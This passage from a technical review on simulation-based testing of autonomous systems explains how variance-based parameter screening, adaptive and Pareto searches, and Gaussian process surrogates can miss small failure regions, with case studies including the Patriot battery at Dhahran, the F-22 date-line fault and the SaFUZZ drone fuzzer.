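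Calculating both indices for every parameter takes n(M + 2) runs, usually with a much larger n than Morris needs. By convention, a parameter can be left out if its total effect is below 0.01, but *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) uses 0.001. *Uncertainty quantification in model discovery by distilling interpretable material constitutive models* (2025) uses 0.0001 and notes that the method draws no clear line between relevant and irrelevant parameters. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the standard indices also require parameters to vary independently. Mission parameters often don't, because some combinations of values are invalid.

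### A pocket that the screen removes

In the running example, let Y be 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it passes. The vehicle fails in 4.01% of scenarios, so the variance of Y is 0.0401 × 0.9599, or 0.0385. The value of x5 changes the verdict only if x1, x6 and x7 all lie in the bands that define pocket B, which happens with probability 0.001. In those cases the vehicle fails for a tenth of the values of x5, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average variance is therefore 0.001 × 0.09 = 0.00009, and

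T5 = 0.00009 / 0.0385 = 0.0023

| Parameter | First-order index | Total effect | Result with a cut-off of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.17 each | 0.83 each | Keep |
| x5, x6, x7 | 0.000002 each | 0.0023 each | Leave out |
| x3, x4, x8 | 0 | 0 | Leave out |

The tester now fixes x5. Nine tenths of its range lies outside the band, so the chosen value probably does too. In that case, the search space no longer contains pocket B, and no number of further runs can find it. If the tester also fixes x6 and x7, choosing all three values at random, the search space still contains the pocket only once in 1,000 times.

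Leaving out x5 is sound by the index's standard. Lo Piano and colleagues note that fixing a parameter at a random value gives the output a mean squared error of 2 × T × Var(Y). For a pass/fail output, this is the probability that the verdict changes, here 0.00018, or about 1 scenario in 5,600. An error of that size can be ignored when estimating the overall failure rate, but not when looking for every failure region, because the missing failures make up all of pocket B.

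More generally, if a parameter matters only in one pocket of volume v, its total effect is less than v / Var(Y). With a cut-off of 0.01 and the variance above, the screen will drop such a parameter whenever the pocket fills less than about 1/2,600 of the space. Large failure regions elsewhere raise the variance, which makes the screen more likely to drop the parameter. If the developers corrected the fault behind region A, the total effect of x5 would rise from 0.0023 to 0.90, although pocket B would not change.

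A stricter cut-off of 0.001 would keep x5 if the tester knew the index exactly. In practice the tester has to estimate it, for instance by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in x5. If the verdict is the same within every pair, the estimate is exactly zero and x5 falls below any cut-off. The verdict differs in 0.018% of such pairs, so a 95% chance of finding at least one difference requires about 16,600 pairs, or about 166,000 runs in a Sobol screen of all eight parameters. A Morris screen with 25 baselines has less than a 0.5% chance of detecting that x5 changes the verdict, and at most a 2.3% chance that any of its 225 runs falls in pocket B.

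Plotting the failure rate against one parameter is no better. The vehicle fails in 4.1% of scenarios within the band of x5 that triggers pocket B and in 4.0% of scenarios outside it. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1.7 million random runs.

The usual checks on a screen have the same weakness. Sarrazin and colleagues repeatedly resample the completed runs and treat a screen as stable when the indices barely change between resamples. If every pair for x5 gave a difference of zero, so does every resample, and the screen looks perfectly stable. They also propose fixing the excluded parameters and testing whether the distribution of outputs changes, but they deliberately set this test to allow very small effects. With x5 fixed outside its band, the test would have to distinguish a failure rate of 4.00% from one of 4.01%. At their significance level, that takes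 roughly 760 million runs with x5 fixed and as many with it free.

### Screening on margins and internal events

*sensobol* (2021) points out that variance may be a poor measure when the output is highly skewed. A pass/fail verdict with rare failures is extremely skewed, but the simulator produces other outputs that change across much more of the parameter space.

Mullins ran 40,000 underwater scenarios ten times each. Between 2 and 3 a.m., the tidal current was so strong that the vehicle calculated it had too little fuel and turned back early. The variance in its closest distance to the survey area rose sharply then, but the variance in mission success was lower than in other parts of the scenario space. A tester who looked only at mission success could easily have missed the change in behaviour.

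Suppose the safety margin in the running example starts to shrink at a distance of 0.1 outside each edge of pocket B's bands. The margin then responds in a region 0.3 wide in each of four parameters, which is 81 times the size of the pocket. A set of 369 random runs has a 95% chance of reaching this region. The benefit disappears if the margin drops abruptly at the edge.

Even then, events inside the software can help. Suppose the vehicle enters an emergency mode whenever x6 and x7 are both in their bands, whether or not it goes on to fail. It does so in 1% of runs, and x6 and x7 each have a total effect of 0.91 on whether it enters that mode. To keep x5, a tester would need a different event, such as a manoeuvre to avoid the second vessel. Testers should therefore screen on several outputs and leave out a parameter only if it falls below the cut-off for all of them.

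### Repeating the screen near known failures

Once a search has found failures, the tester can check which parameters those failures have in common. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) uses an index that compares a parameter's distribution among failing scenarios with its distribution among all scenarios. The index is 0 if the two distributions are the same and close to 1 if failures occur only in a very narrow range of the parameter's values.

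Over all failures in the running example, the index for x5 is only 0.002, because 400 of every 401 failing scenarios are in region A. For failures in pocket B alone, it is 0.9, the same as for x1, x6 and x7. The tester should therefore sort the failures by region before repeating the screen. The tester should also sample evenly within each region, since runs that an adaptive search has clustered along one edge would distort the index. Derennes and colleagues generate such a sample by starting from random scenarios and moving in steps towards worse outcomes. Computing the index from that sample takes no more simulation.

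They also show that a parameter can affect how severe a failure is without affecting whether it happens. In their example, the output is x1 when x1 is at most 3 and x1 + |x2| when x1 is above 3, and the system fails when the output exceeds 3. The index for influence on whether failure occurs is 0.999 for x1 and 0 for x2. A second index, for influence on the output once the system has failed, is 0.08 for x1 and 0.77 for x2. A tester who fixed x2 would still find the failure but could badly misjudge its severity.

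Repeating the screen restores only parameters that matter in regions the search has already hit. If the search has found only region A, the new screen will again select x1 and x2.

### Letting excluded parameters vary

A search can vary a parameter while leaving it out of its calculations. RAPT's sensitivity scaling can ignore some parameters when measuring distance, but the program still draws candidates from the full range of every parameter, so a run can still land in pocket B by chance. The disadvantage is that outcomes can differ for reasons the search's calculations don't include. In the driving case study, scenarios with the same speed and safe distance gave different safety results because of conditions such as road geometry, which the optimizer did not take into account. If the program logs the ignored values, the tester can check later whether they explain an odd result.

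If a parameter has to stay fixed in most runs, for instance because changing it requires rebuilding the simulated environment, the tester can set aside a small share of runs in which all parameters vary uniformly. With 100,000 runs in total, setting aside 5% gives a 39% chance of hitting pocket B. Raising that chance to 95% requires setting aside about 30%.

The tester should also record each exclusion when making it, including the fixed value, the outputs and number of runs in the screen, the estimated index, and the reason. Whoever writes the final test report will need the reason, because "the vehicle has no sensor that could detect this" is a much stronger one than "the index was below 0.01".

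### Tracing what a safety property depends on

A tester with access to the software can check whether a parameter can affect a requirement at all, instead of measuring how often it does. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) starts from a single safety property and keeps only the control logic and physics relevant to it. The property requires a drone to deploy its parachute within a set time if the battery runs low in flight. A flaw in the controller blocked deployment when the drone was outside a certain altitude range.

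The reduced system kept only two of the controller's operating modes, waypoint flight and parachute descent, and left out others such as take-off and landing. It also reduced the physical state to battery level and altitude. A run took less than half a second, compared with about 25 seconds for the full simulation. Of 200 runs with varied conditions and controller settings, 80 violated the property. After a patch, none of 200 runs did.

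Tracing could keep x5 in the running example however small pocket B is, because it needs only one path from the second vessel's bearing to the steering command. But a path may run through the physical world as well as the code. For example, a strong current drains the battery faster, so a property about battery level can depend on the current even if the parachute logic never reads it. If a neural network takes in all the sensor data at once, nearly every parameter may have a path to every output, so tracing rules out very little.

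Sayom and Garcia tested one platform, one property and one flaw. They already knew the flaw when they built the reduced system, and they left out the modes that played no part in it. As evidence that the full and reduced systems agree, they report that both fail under the same conditions, but this does not rule out a different failure in the parts they removed. A tester looking for unknown failures would also have to run a sample of scenarios in the full simulation, including some that the reduced system passes, and compare the verdicts.

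## Why an adaptive search stays on one boundary and misses others

An adaptive search uses earlier runs to predict where failures lie and samples there, so it can miss a region that none of those runs hit. Adding runs may not help, because the search may place them all near failures it has already found. In the running example, the first batch usually determines which region the search stays in.

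### Lock-in in the running example

Suppose the first batch is 500 uniform runs. About 20 of them land in region A, and there is a 95% chance that none lands in pocket B. If none does, every failure so far is in A. The program then chooses further scenarios with RAPT's nearest-neighbour score, which multiplies the disagreement among a candidate's neighbours by their mean distance. A candidate therefore scores above zero only if one of its neighbours is a failure from A, whether or not the candidate itself lies in B. A search that selects for a high predicted probability of failure has the same problem, because its surrogate model was trained on failures only from A.

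As runs accumulate around A, only candidates close to A still have failures among their neighbours, so new batches settle on A's edge. Every scenario there has x1 close to 0.8 or above, so none can hit pocket B, which requires x1 between 0.3 and 0.4. If 9,500 further runs all go there, the chance of having hit B is still the 5% from the first batch, compared with 63% for 10,000 uniform runs. If B did not depend on x1, about 1 in 1,000 of the runs just outside A would hit it.

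Sensitivity scaling, which shrinks distances along unimportant parameters, can make the search even more likely to stay on one boundary. After 500 runs, a classification tree would probably give weight only to x1 and x2. Two scenarios that differ only in x5, x6 and x7 would then count as nearly identical, so a few passing runs with similar values of x1 and x2 would make B look densely sampled.

The number of candidates that RAPT draws for each batch also affects whether it can find B. Suppose a batch holds 500 scenarios and only 300 candidates score above zero. RAPT fills the other 200 places with candidates tied at zero, which amounts to random sampling if the program breaks ties at random. If RAPT draws ten times as many candidates, about 3,000 score above zero, more than enough to fill the batch. Drawing more candidates therefore removes the last runs that could have hit B.

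### When distance can pull the search away

Whether the search leaves A's edge depends on the exponents g, on disagreement, and v, on distance. Suppose the search has also hit one failure far from A. With ten neighbours per candidate, 25 pairs of neighbours disagree on A's edge, where half the neighbours failed, and 9 pairs disagree near the isolated failure. If all these neighbours are equally far away at first, the search prefers A's edge until its runs there are dense enough for the shorter distances to outweigh the greater disagreement. Halving the distances between runs takes 2^D times as many runs in a space with D parameters, so the density at A's edge has to grow by a factor of

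(25/9)^(g × D / v)

With both exponents at 1, this factor is about 8 for two parameters and 3,500 for eight. For eight parameters, increasing v to 2 lowers the factor to about 60, and increasing v to 8 lowers it to about 3. But with a higher v, the search spreads its runs more evenly and maps each boundary less precisely, and no value of v helps where all the neighbours passed.

Distances between scenarios also become more similar as parameters are added. Two random scenarios are on average 0.52 apart with two parameters and 1.13 apart with eight. The standard deviation is about 0.25 in both cases, so it falls from 48% of the mean distance to 22%. With two parameters, a candidate's tenth-nearest run is roughly three times as far away as its nearest, but with eight it is only a third farther away. The distance factor therefore varies little between candidates when there are many parameters,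 and the ranking depends mostly on disagreement.

When Mullins tested a search on an artificial problem with two parameters, the share of runs near boundaries began to fall once the search had covered all of them. He took this as a sign that the search was exploring the rest of the space. It needed fewer than 1,000 runs for this problem, but more than 10,000 to cover 90% of the boundaries in a similar problem with three parameters.

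His underwater study with 18 parameters also gives some evidence against lock-in. Compared with a space-filling design, the adaptive search placed 20% fewer samples on the most common type of boundary and at least 50% more on the others. However, the space-filling design had also reached those other types, so the comparison provides no evidence about boundaries that both searches missed. The large first batch of 10,000 runs also made the search more likely to hit small pockets at the start.

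### Lock-in in other kinds of search

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes global surrogate models, which approximate the whole space and support exploration, from local ones, which approximate a region of interest and support exploitation. But a global model can also keep the search in one region if the search samples only where the model predicts failure. In *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) train a classifier on all completed runs and then draw 30 new scenarios per round from the region where the classifier predicts failure. In the running example, that region would be A.

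Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios with the worst outcomes, then combines them and makes small random changes, called mutations, to produce the next generation. New scenarios therefore tend to resemble earlier failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a method labelled QD found many failures with little diversity, because it concentrates on mutating a failing test once it has found one. Some searches start from failures recorded during the system's training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count only new failures, because such a search can return the recorded ones.

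Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure from runs that deliberately over-represent failures. It draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and weights each failing run by p/q to correct for the difference. In each round, the cross-entropy method draws scenarios from the current proposal, keeps those with the worst outcomes, and fits the next proposal to them. If the scenarios it keeps all come from region A, the next proposal will be concentrated there.

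Suppose the proposal becomes uniform over region A. Every run fails and has a weight of 0.04, so the estimated failure probability is 4% with a standard error of zero. The effective sample size, which drops when a few runs carry most of the weight, equals the full number of runs. Both diagnostics look perfect, although the proposal can never produce a scenario in B. The true probability is 4.01%, so the estimate is only slightly too low. If B were as large as A, the estimate would be half the true value, with the same diagnostics.

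Mixing in a few uniform runs makes the estimate correct on average, but most searches would still miss B and show no sign of it. If 10 of 10,000 runs are uniform, the chance that one of them hits B is 0.1%. A run that did would have a weight of 1,000, which would raise the estimate from 4% to 14% and cut the effective sample size from nearly 10,000 to 2.

In adaptive stress testing, a program uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to choose a disturbance, such as sensor noise, at each moment of a simulation. It looks for likely failures and tends to settle on one. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) compared adaptive stress testing with the cross-entropy method and with their own method, which trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances. They first collected 1,000 failures for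 each of five problems by plain random simulation. For a simulated lunar lander, this took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of these failures with at least one of the method's samples nearby.

Three of the problems had two separate groups of failures, and on these both older methods covered less than half. The cross-entropy method's proposal combined two bell-shaped distributions, so it could in principle have represented both groups. On the lander, 91% of the samples from adaptive stress testing failed, but they covered only 3% of the known failures. Only 67% of the diffusion method's samples failed, but they covered 88% of the known failures.

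A method can have low coverage even when it hasn't missed a separate region. On an F-16 autopilot, Delecki and colleagues identified only one group of failures, and adaptive stress testing covered just 0.2% of them.

### How well Pareto search covers failure regions

Many evolutionary searches pursue several objectives at once, such as a small distance to a pedestrian and a high speed at that moment. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as bad for the vehicle on every objective and worse on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that a search for this front cannot cover a failure region well.

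Sorokin and colleagues argue that with two objectives, the failing outcomes fill an area on a plot of one objective against the other, while the front is at most a curve. In general, the failing outcomes have as many dimensions as there are objectives, and the front has at least one fewer. They argue that, in the scenario space too, the scenarios on the front have at least one fewer dimension than the failure region.

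The front therefore cannot fill a region, but because it is a curve, it can still pass through every region. A tester who wants at least one failure from each region has a bigger problem when all the failures in one region are milder than failures elsewhere. If the car can hit the pedestrian at 2 metres per second in one part of the space and at no more than 1 metre per second in another, the slower collisions never reach the front.

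To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues ran a grid of scenarios and took the failing ones as a reference set Z. Their Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is the average distance from each failure in Z to the nearest failure that the search found:

CID = (1/|Z|) × Σ (distance from z to the nearest failure found), summed over every z in Z

Here |Z| is the number of failures in the reference set. A lower CID means better coverage. In their illustration with two failure regions, a search that covered both well had a CID of 0.084, one with only a few points in each had 0.163, and one that covered a single region well but missed the other had 0.237.

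The first case study tested an industrial automated parking system and varied three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking. The reference grid had 25 values per parameter, or 15,625 runs. Sorokin and colleagues gave each search 2,000 runs and repeated it ten times. They compared uniform random search with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidate scenarios through the space. They also tested a version of NSGA-II that rewarded distance from earlier tests and replaced some of the worst candidates with random ones. The table gives the average CID for three increasingly strict definitions of failure.

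| Share of grid runs that failed | Random search | OMOPSO | NSGA-II with added diversity | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.231 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.326 | 0.243 | 0.338 |
| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.438 |

Random search had the best average in every row, although its advantage over NSGA-II in the last row was not statistically significant. In one run with the broadest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were clustered while those from random search were spread across the failing area. The measure counts every failure found during the search, not just those on the final front, so this clustering explains the result more directly than the argument about dimensions.

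The second case study altered images of the handwritten digit 5 until a neural network misread them. Random search again covered the failures better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO under all three definitions of failure. Across both studies, the added diversity closed an average of 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search. Random search was still significantly better in four of the six comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. However, NSGA-II found its first failure sooner. Under the strictest definition in the parking study, it took 3.4 iterations on average, compared with 10 for random search.

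These results come from small problems with fairly common failures. Even the smallest set of failures in the parking study filled 0.4% of the grid, 40 times the share of pocket B. The advantage of random search shrank as failures became rarer, and in one run with the strictest definition it found only 10 failures. A grid with 25 values for each of eight parameters would take about 150 billion runs, and a coarser grid could miss small regions. CID also changes little when a search misses a small pocket. In the running example, covering A densely and missing B entirely would raise CID by only about 0.0015 compared with covering both.

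The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of search methods. Sorokin and Kerscher tested a similar parking system and counted two failures as distinct if their distance and speed values fell in different cells of a grid. On average, their classifier-guided search found 93 distinct failures and random search found 28. This count is based on differences in outcome, so failures from nearly the same scenario can count separately if they differ in severity.

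Later comparisons with random search are mixed. *STELLAR* (2026), which tests applications built on language models, matched or exceeded random search in coverage of failure clusters in two navigation studies. In *Dynasto* (2026), which tests automated driving, a genetic search found slightly more clusters than random search, but the difference was not significant. Dynasto's clusters come from the failures the searches found, so the count excludes any region that all of them missed.

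Other work measures coverage of the Pareto front. *TESTNAV* (2026) found that a Pareto search recovered a broad front better than random search. *Zoom, Don't Wander* (2026) compared optimisation methods on 114 datasets and found that effort spent on keeping solutions diverse reduced coverage of the front for the same number of evaluations. Neither result contradicts Sorokin and colleagues, because covering the front is a different task from covering the failure regions.

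### Pockets that ROBOGATE's second stage excludes

A search can also stay on one boundary because it follows a fixed rule for where to sample next. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tests robot arms that pick up and place objects, varying eight parameters that include friction, mass and the number of obstacles. The first stage spreads 10,000 runs evenly over the parameter space for each of two robots. For one of the robots, the program then divides each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and keeps the bins with a failure rate between 30% and 70%. The second stage places another 10,000 runs where every continuous parameter falls in one of its kept bins.

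In the running example, the failure rate is 20% in the bins of x1 and x2 above 0.8 and at most about 4% in every other bin. No bin reaches 30%, so the second stage would have nowhere to sample. Kim's robot failed in two thirds of the first-stage runs, so this problem did not arise.

Suppose the tester lowers the limits to 10% and 30% and applies them only to x1 and x2. The second stage then samples only scenarios in which both parameters are above 0.8. These scenarios make up region A, so no run can hit B. Every run fails, so the tester can't tell where A's edge lies. A hit in B during the first stage would hardly change this, because B causes failures in only 0.1% of the scenarios in its x1 bin.

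More generally, the rule excludes any pocket that requires even one parameter value from a bin outside the limits. It drops a bin in which the robot fails in 25% of runs. Kim also places at least one obstacle in every second-stage scenario, which excludes failures that occur only in an empty workspace. Kim allocates 30% of the runs to scenarios with low friction and heavy objects, where earlier results showed the steepest change in failure rate.

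The second stage improved Kim's statistical model of failure risk, raising its score for separating failures from successes (the area under the ROC curve) from 0.754 to 0.780. But the stage's coverage of the zone with failure rates of 30% to 70% was 31.1%, below the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges.

### Signs of lock-in in the run log

A run log shows where a search has stopped sampling, but not whether the system fails there. A vehicle that fails only in region A could produce the same log as one that also fails in region B. The signs below are therefore reasons to sample elsewhere, for instance with runs reserved for uniform sampling or with an independent search.

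| What to record for each batch | Reading that suggests lock-in |
|---|---|
| Range of each parameter, and of each pair of parameters | Large parts of a range stay empty, such as all values of x1 below 0.7 |
| Distance from each new failure to the nearest earlier one | The distance keeps shrinking while the number of failures rises |
| Number of failure clusters | New failures keep joining existing clusters |
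| Disagreement and distance factors of the selected candidates | The selected candidates are always closer to past runs than the average candidate |
| Share of selected candidates with a score of zero | The share falls to zero, so no places in the batch go to random candidates |
| Weights and effective sample size, in importance sampling | One failing run suddenly dominates the estimate |

The tester should compare the parameter ranges in the log with what uniform sampling would give. Of 9,500 uniform runs, about 6,650 would have x1 below 0.7, so chance cannot explain a log with none. Checking each parameter separately is not enough, because a search can cover the full range of both x1 and x2 without ever combining a low x1 with a high x2.

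A growing list of failures is weak evidence that a search is finding new failure regions. For each system it tested, Dynasto grouped roughly 200 unique failures into about 12 patterns. Adaptive stress testing on the lunar lander had a high failure rate despite severe lock-in.

A tester who starts a search from failures in an older log should first rerun those scenarios on the current software. Xu and colleagues took 4,547 parking scenarios recorded during an agent's training and reran them with the final agent. It passed 71 scenarios recorded as failures and failed 20 recorded as passes. A search that started from the old labels could have used its runs around failures that no longer existed.

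## Sudden switches in the system's logic that mislead the surrogate model

A surrogate model can mislead a search even when the search has found no failures, because most such models are built on the assumption that nearby scenarios have similar outcomes. Autonomy software breaks this assumption when it switches from one behaviour to another. If a switch causes failure only in a narrow band of conditions, every run may miss the band, and the model then predicts success inside it with high confidence.

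### How a Gaussian process predicts between runs

A Gaussian process treats the safety margins of any two scenarios as correlated, and more strongly the closer together the scenarios are. A formula called the kernel sets the strength of this correlation. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, use a common one, the squared exponential. For a single parameter x it can take the form

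k(x, x′) = τ² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the margin over the whole range, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the margin changes noticeably. The program usually sets both to the values that make the observed margins most probable.

Let y be the list of observed margins and m their overall mean. K is the table of kernel values between every pair of completed runs, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between a new scenario x and each run. The prediction at x then has this mean and variance:

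μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = τ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted combination of the observed margins, in which nearby runs usually count most. The second formula does not include the observed margins, which affect the standard deviation σ(x) only through τ and ℓ. The model's uncertainty estimate therefore depends mainly on the distance to the nearest runs.

### Eleven passing runs with a failure between them

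Suppose an underwater vehicle has one scenario parameter, its battery charge x at the start of the mission, scaled from 0 to 1. The software estimates the vehicle's remaining range as 10x kilometres. The vehicle continues its survey if this estimate is above 4.5 kilometres and turns for home if it is below 4.2 kilometres. The programmers forgot the values in between, where the vehicle holds its last steering command and passes too close to an obstacle, with a margin of −20 metres. It fails only when x is between 0.42 and 0.45.

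The tester runs x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. All eleven runs pass, with margins between 30 and 70 metres, including 52 metres at 0.4 and 48 metres at 0.5. Suppose the fit gives a mean of 50 metres, τ = 20 metres and ℓ = 0.2.

From only the two runs on either side of the band, the model predicts a margin of 50.6 metres at x = 0.435, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The true margin is 88 standard deviations below this prediction. With τ and ℓ unchanged, adding the other nine runs can only reduce the standard deviation.

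Part of the error comes from the length scale. No run hit the band, so the program fitted a length scale to the eleven margins that is too long, as if the response changed slowly everywhere. A Lipschitz constant estimated from runs that missed the steepest slope can be too low for the same reason.

### A convergence test that passes

Engineers often stop a search of this kind when the predicted margin is large compared with its uncertainty. The test uses the ratio

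U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x)

and ends the search when U is at least 2 at every candidate scenario. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) describes this as the classical rule in active-learning Kriging, where Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process. According to *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey and benchmark, the rule keeps the probability of misclassifying any candidate below 2.28%. The survey calls it "extremely conservative" because it often leads to unnecessary runs.

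In the battery example, U is 63 in the middle of the failing band. The standard deviation between runs is at most 0.88 metres, so if the predicted margin never falls below 25 metres, U is at least 28 everywhere and the search stops. It would still stop if the threshold were raised from 2 to 10. The 2.28% is calculated from the model, so it means little if the model's smoothness assumption is wrong. Evenly spaced runs would be certain to hit the band only if they were less than 0.03 apart, which takes about 35 runs.

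A related stopping rule has also failed on benchmark problems. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, studied systems that fail if any one of several components fails. The rule added up the model's misclassification probabilities over a large random population, divided the total by the number of predicted failures, and ended the search when the result was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds. In 198 runs, the model misestimated at least one component's failures by more than a factor of two, and all 198 underestimated the overall failure probability. The rule accepted 17 of these runs, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value.

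The other 181 runs used up their budget without satisfying the rule, so failure to converge was a useful warning. Yeh recommends checking coverage regardless of how the runs are chosen.

### Where the switches come from

Autonomy software contains many rules that can change a vehicle's behaviour abruptly.

- **Mode changes.** In a 2020 incident described by Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, unreliable GPS and compass signals made a drone drop out of position control into a mode that only held its attitude. The operator did not notice at first, and the drone crashed.
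- **Timers.** Developers might set a drone's mission software to react after 20 seconds without a signal and its autopilot after 60. A 19-second outage then triggers neither response, while a 21-second outage triggers the first.
- **Priority rules.** If avoiding a collision takes priority over following the route, a slightly closer vessel can hand control to a different part of the software.
- **Thresholds on estimates and confidence.** A detector that reports objects only above a confidence of 0.6 ignores one at 0.59. In Mullins's underwater simulations, small errors in the estimated position caused large changes in when the vehicle decided to return home.
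- **Numerical limits.** A counter can overflow, and a compass heading wraps around from 359 degrees to 0. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy, gives the example of a robot that swung its arm dangerously after receiving "infinity" as a joint angle.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software.

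After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot's radar calculated a range gate, the area of sky in which to look for the missile next. The calculation used the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second as a whole number. Converting that number for the calculation lost some precision because the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The error grew in proportion to the time since the last restart.

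| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

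The scenario parameter to vary was hours since the last restart. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. A search limited to 8 hours would have found no failure of this kind, however many runs it made. In a search from 0 to 100 hours, the system would have failed over about four fifths of the range. The effect also grew with the target's speed. The Patriot was originally designed for targets flying at up to about Mach 2, and Scuds flew at about Mach 5.

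On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### The F-22 at the International Date Line

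In February 2007, F-22 fighters on the aircraft's first overseas deployment lost navigation and some communications while flying from Hawaii to Okinawa. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) counted six aircraft, while FlightGlobal reported 12. Several pilots tried to restart the systems without success, and the fighters had to turn back with their refuelling tankers. In a CNN interview reproduced in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, a retired general said that the fuel systems had also failed and that engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours.

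The cause is less certain than that of the Patriot failure. Time reported that the software contained no instructions for crossing the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* blamed the jump in longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not the change of date. According to Burnett and Cobbs (2007), reposted in *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, disputed the link and called the timing a coincidence. The Air Force's own account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only a software issue affecting the navigation system.

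The reported timing fits the longitude explanation. Time reported that the first problems occurred about a third of the way through the flight, and the 180-degree meridian is 22 degrees into the 74 degrees of longitude between the two bases. If that explanation is right, tests would have needed to vary the route's longitude and include some routes that crossed 180 degrees. A flight covering 74 degrees of longitude would cross that meridian from about a fifth of all starting longitudes.

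A search program can mishandle the 180° meridian, just as the software it tests can. If it stores longitude as a number from −180 to 180 and rescales it to the range 0 to 1, neighbouring points on opposite sides of the meridian appear to be as far apart as possible, so the surrogate model treats them as unrelated. Testers can avoid this by measuring distance around a circle, or by making "crosses 180 degrees" a separate parameter.

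### SaFUZZ and state transitions in small drones

Chambers and colleagues built SaFUZZ, a fuzz-testing tool that looks directly for faulty switches. They tested it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group had developed over eight years. The mission software has states such as take-off and hovering, the autopilot has separate flight modes, and a human operator can intervene by radio.

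1. The testers list hazards and write specifications of the mode and state combinations to test, the commands to send, the delays and the environmental conditions.
2. They choose a mission in which the drone will naturally reach the required states.
3. SaFUZZ flies the mission in simulation, waits for the first occurrence of the chosen combination, and sends the command after a random delay.
4. A decision tree classifies the test as passed, failed or invalid. A test is invalid if, for example, the drone never reached the required state.
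5. SaFUZZ groups similar failures, runs more tests around examples from each group, and looks for the smallest combination of conditions that explains the failure.

Three specifications produced 11,160 tests, which took 248 hours. Seventy-seven tests failed, and the tool reduced them to 11 cases. Seven were real faults in state or mode transitions, one was a fault in the autopilot, and three were false alarms caused by missing logic in the decision tree. The development team had found only one of these faults over 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

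Chambers and colleagues then tried to reproduce six of the seven transition faults with a real drone and succeeded with four. In one, the drone ignored a command to land. In another, it switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The other two faults both involved geofences (virtual boundaries around the permitted flying area), which suggests that the simulator modelled geofences poorly.

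In one drone fault, the autopilot's internal mode explained failures that looked random when sorted by time alone. During take-off, the drone sometimes ignored an operator's attempt to take control. This happened in every run when the command came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came after 1 to 5 seconds, and in none when it came later. When the testers sorted the runs by the autopilot's mode at that moment, they found that the drone ignored every command sent in its initial stabilising mode and none sent after it had moved to the next mode.

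The study covers one system and three specifications, and it doesn't compare SaFUZZ with an adaptive search on the same faults. SaFUZZ can also miss transitions that the specifications leave out.

### Models that allow for jumps

Even after a run has hit the failing band, an ordinary Gaussian process has trouble modelling the jump. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) explains that a single length scale has to fit both the smooth regions and the jump. Flowers and colleagues illustrate this with 100 runs of a sine wave that jumps up by 10 over part of its range. The ordinary model treated the sine wave as noise, overestimated the variance and smoothed over the jumps. In an adaptive search, such a model could waste runs in smooth regions while misplacing the failure boundary.

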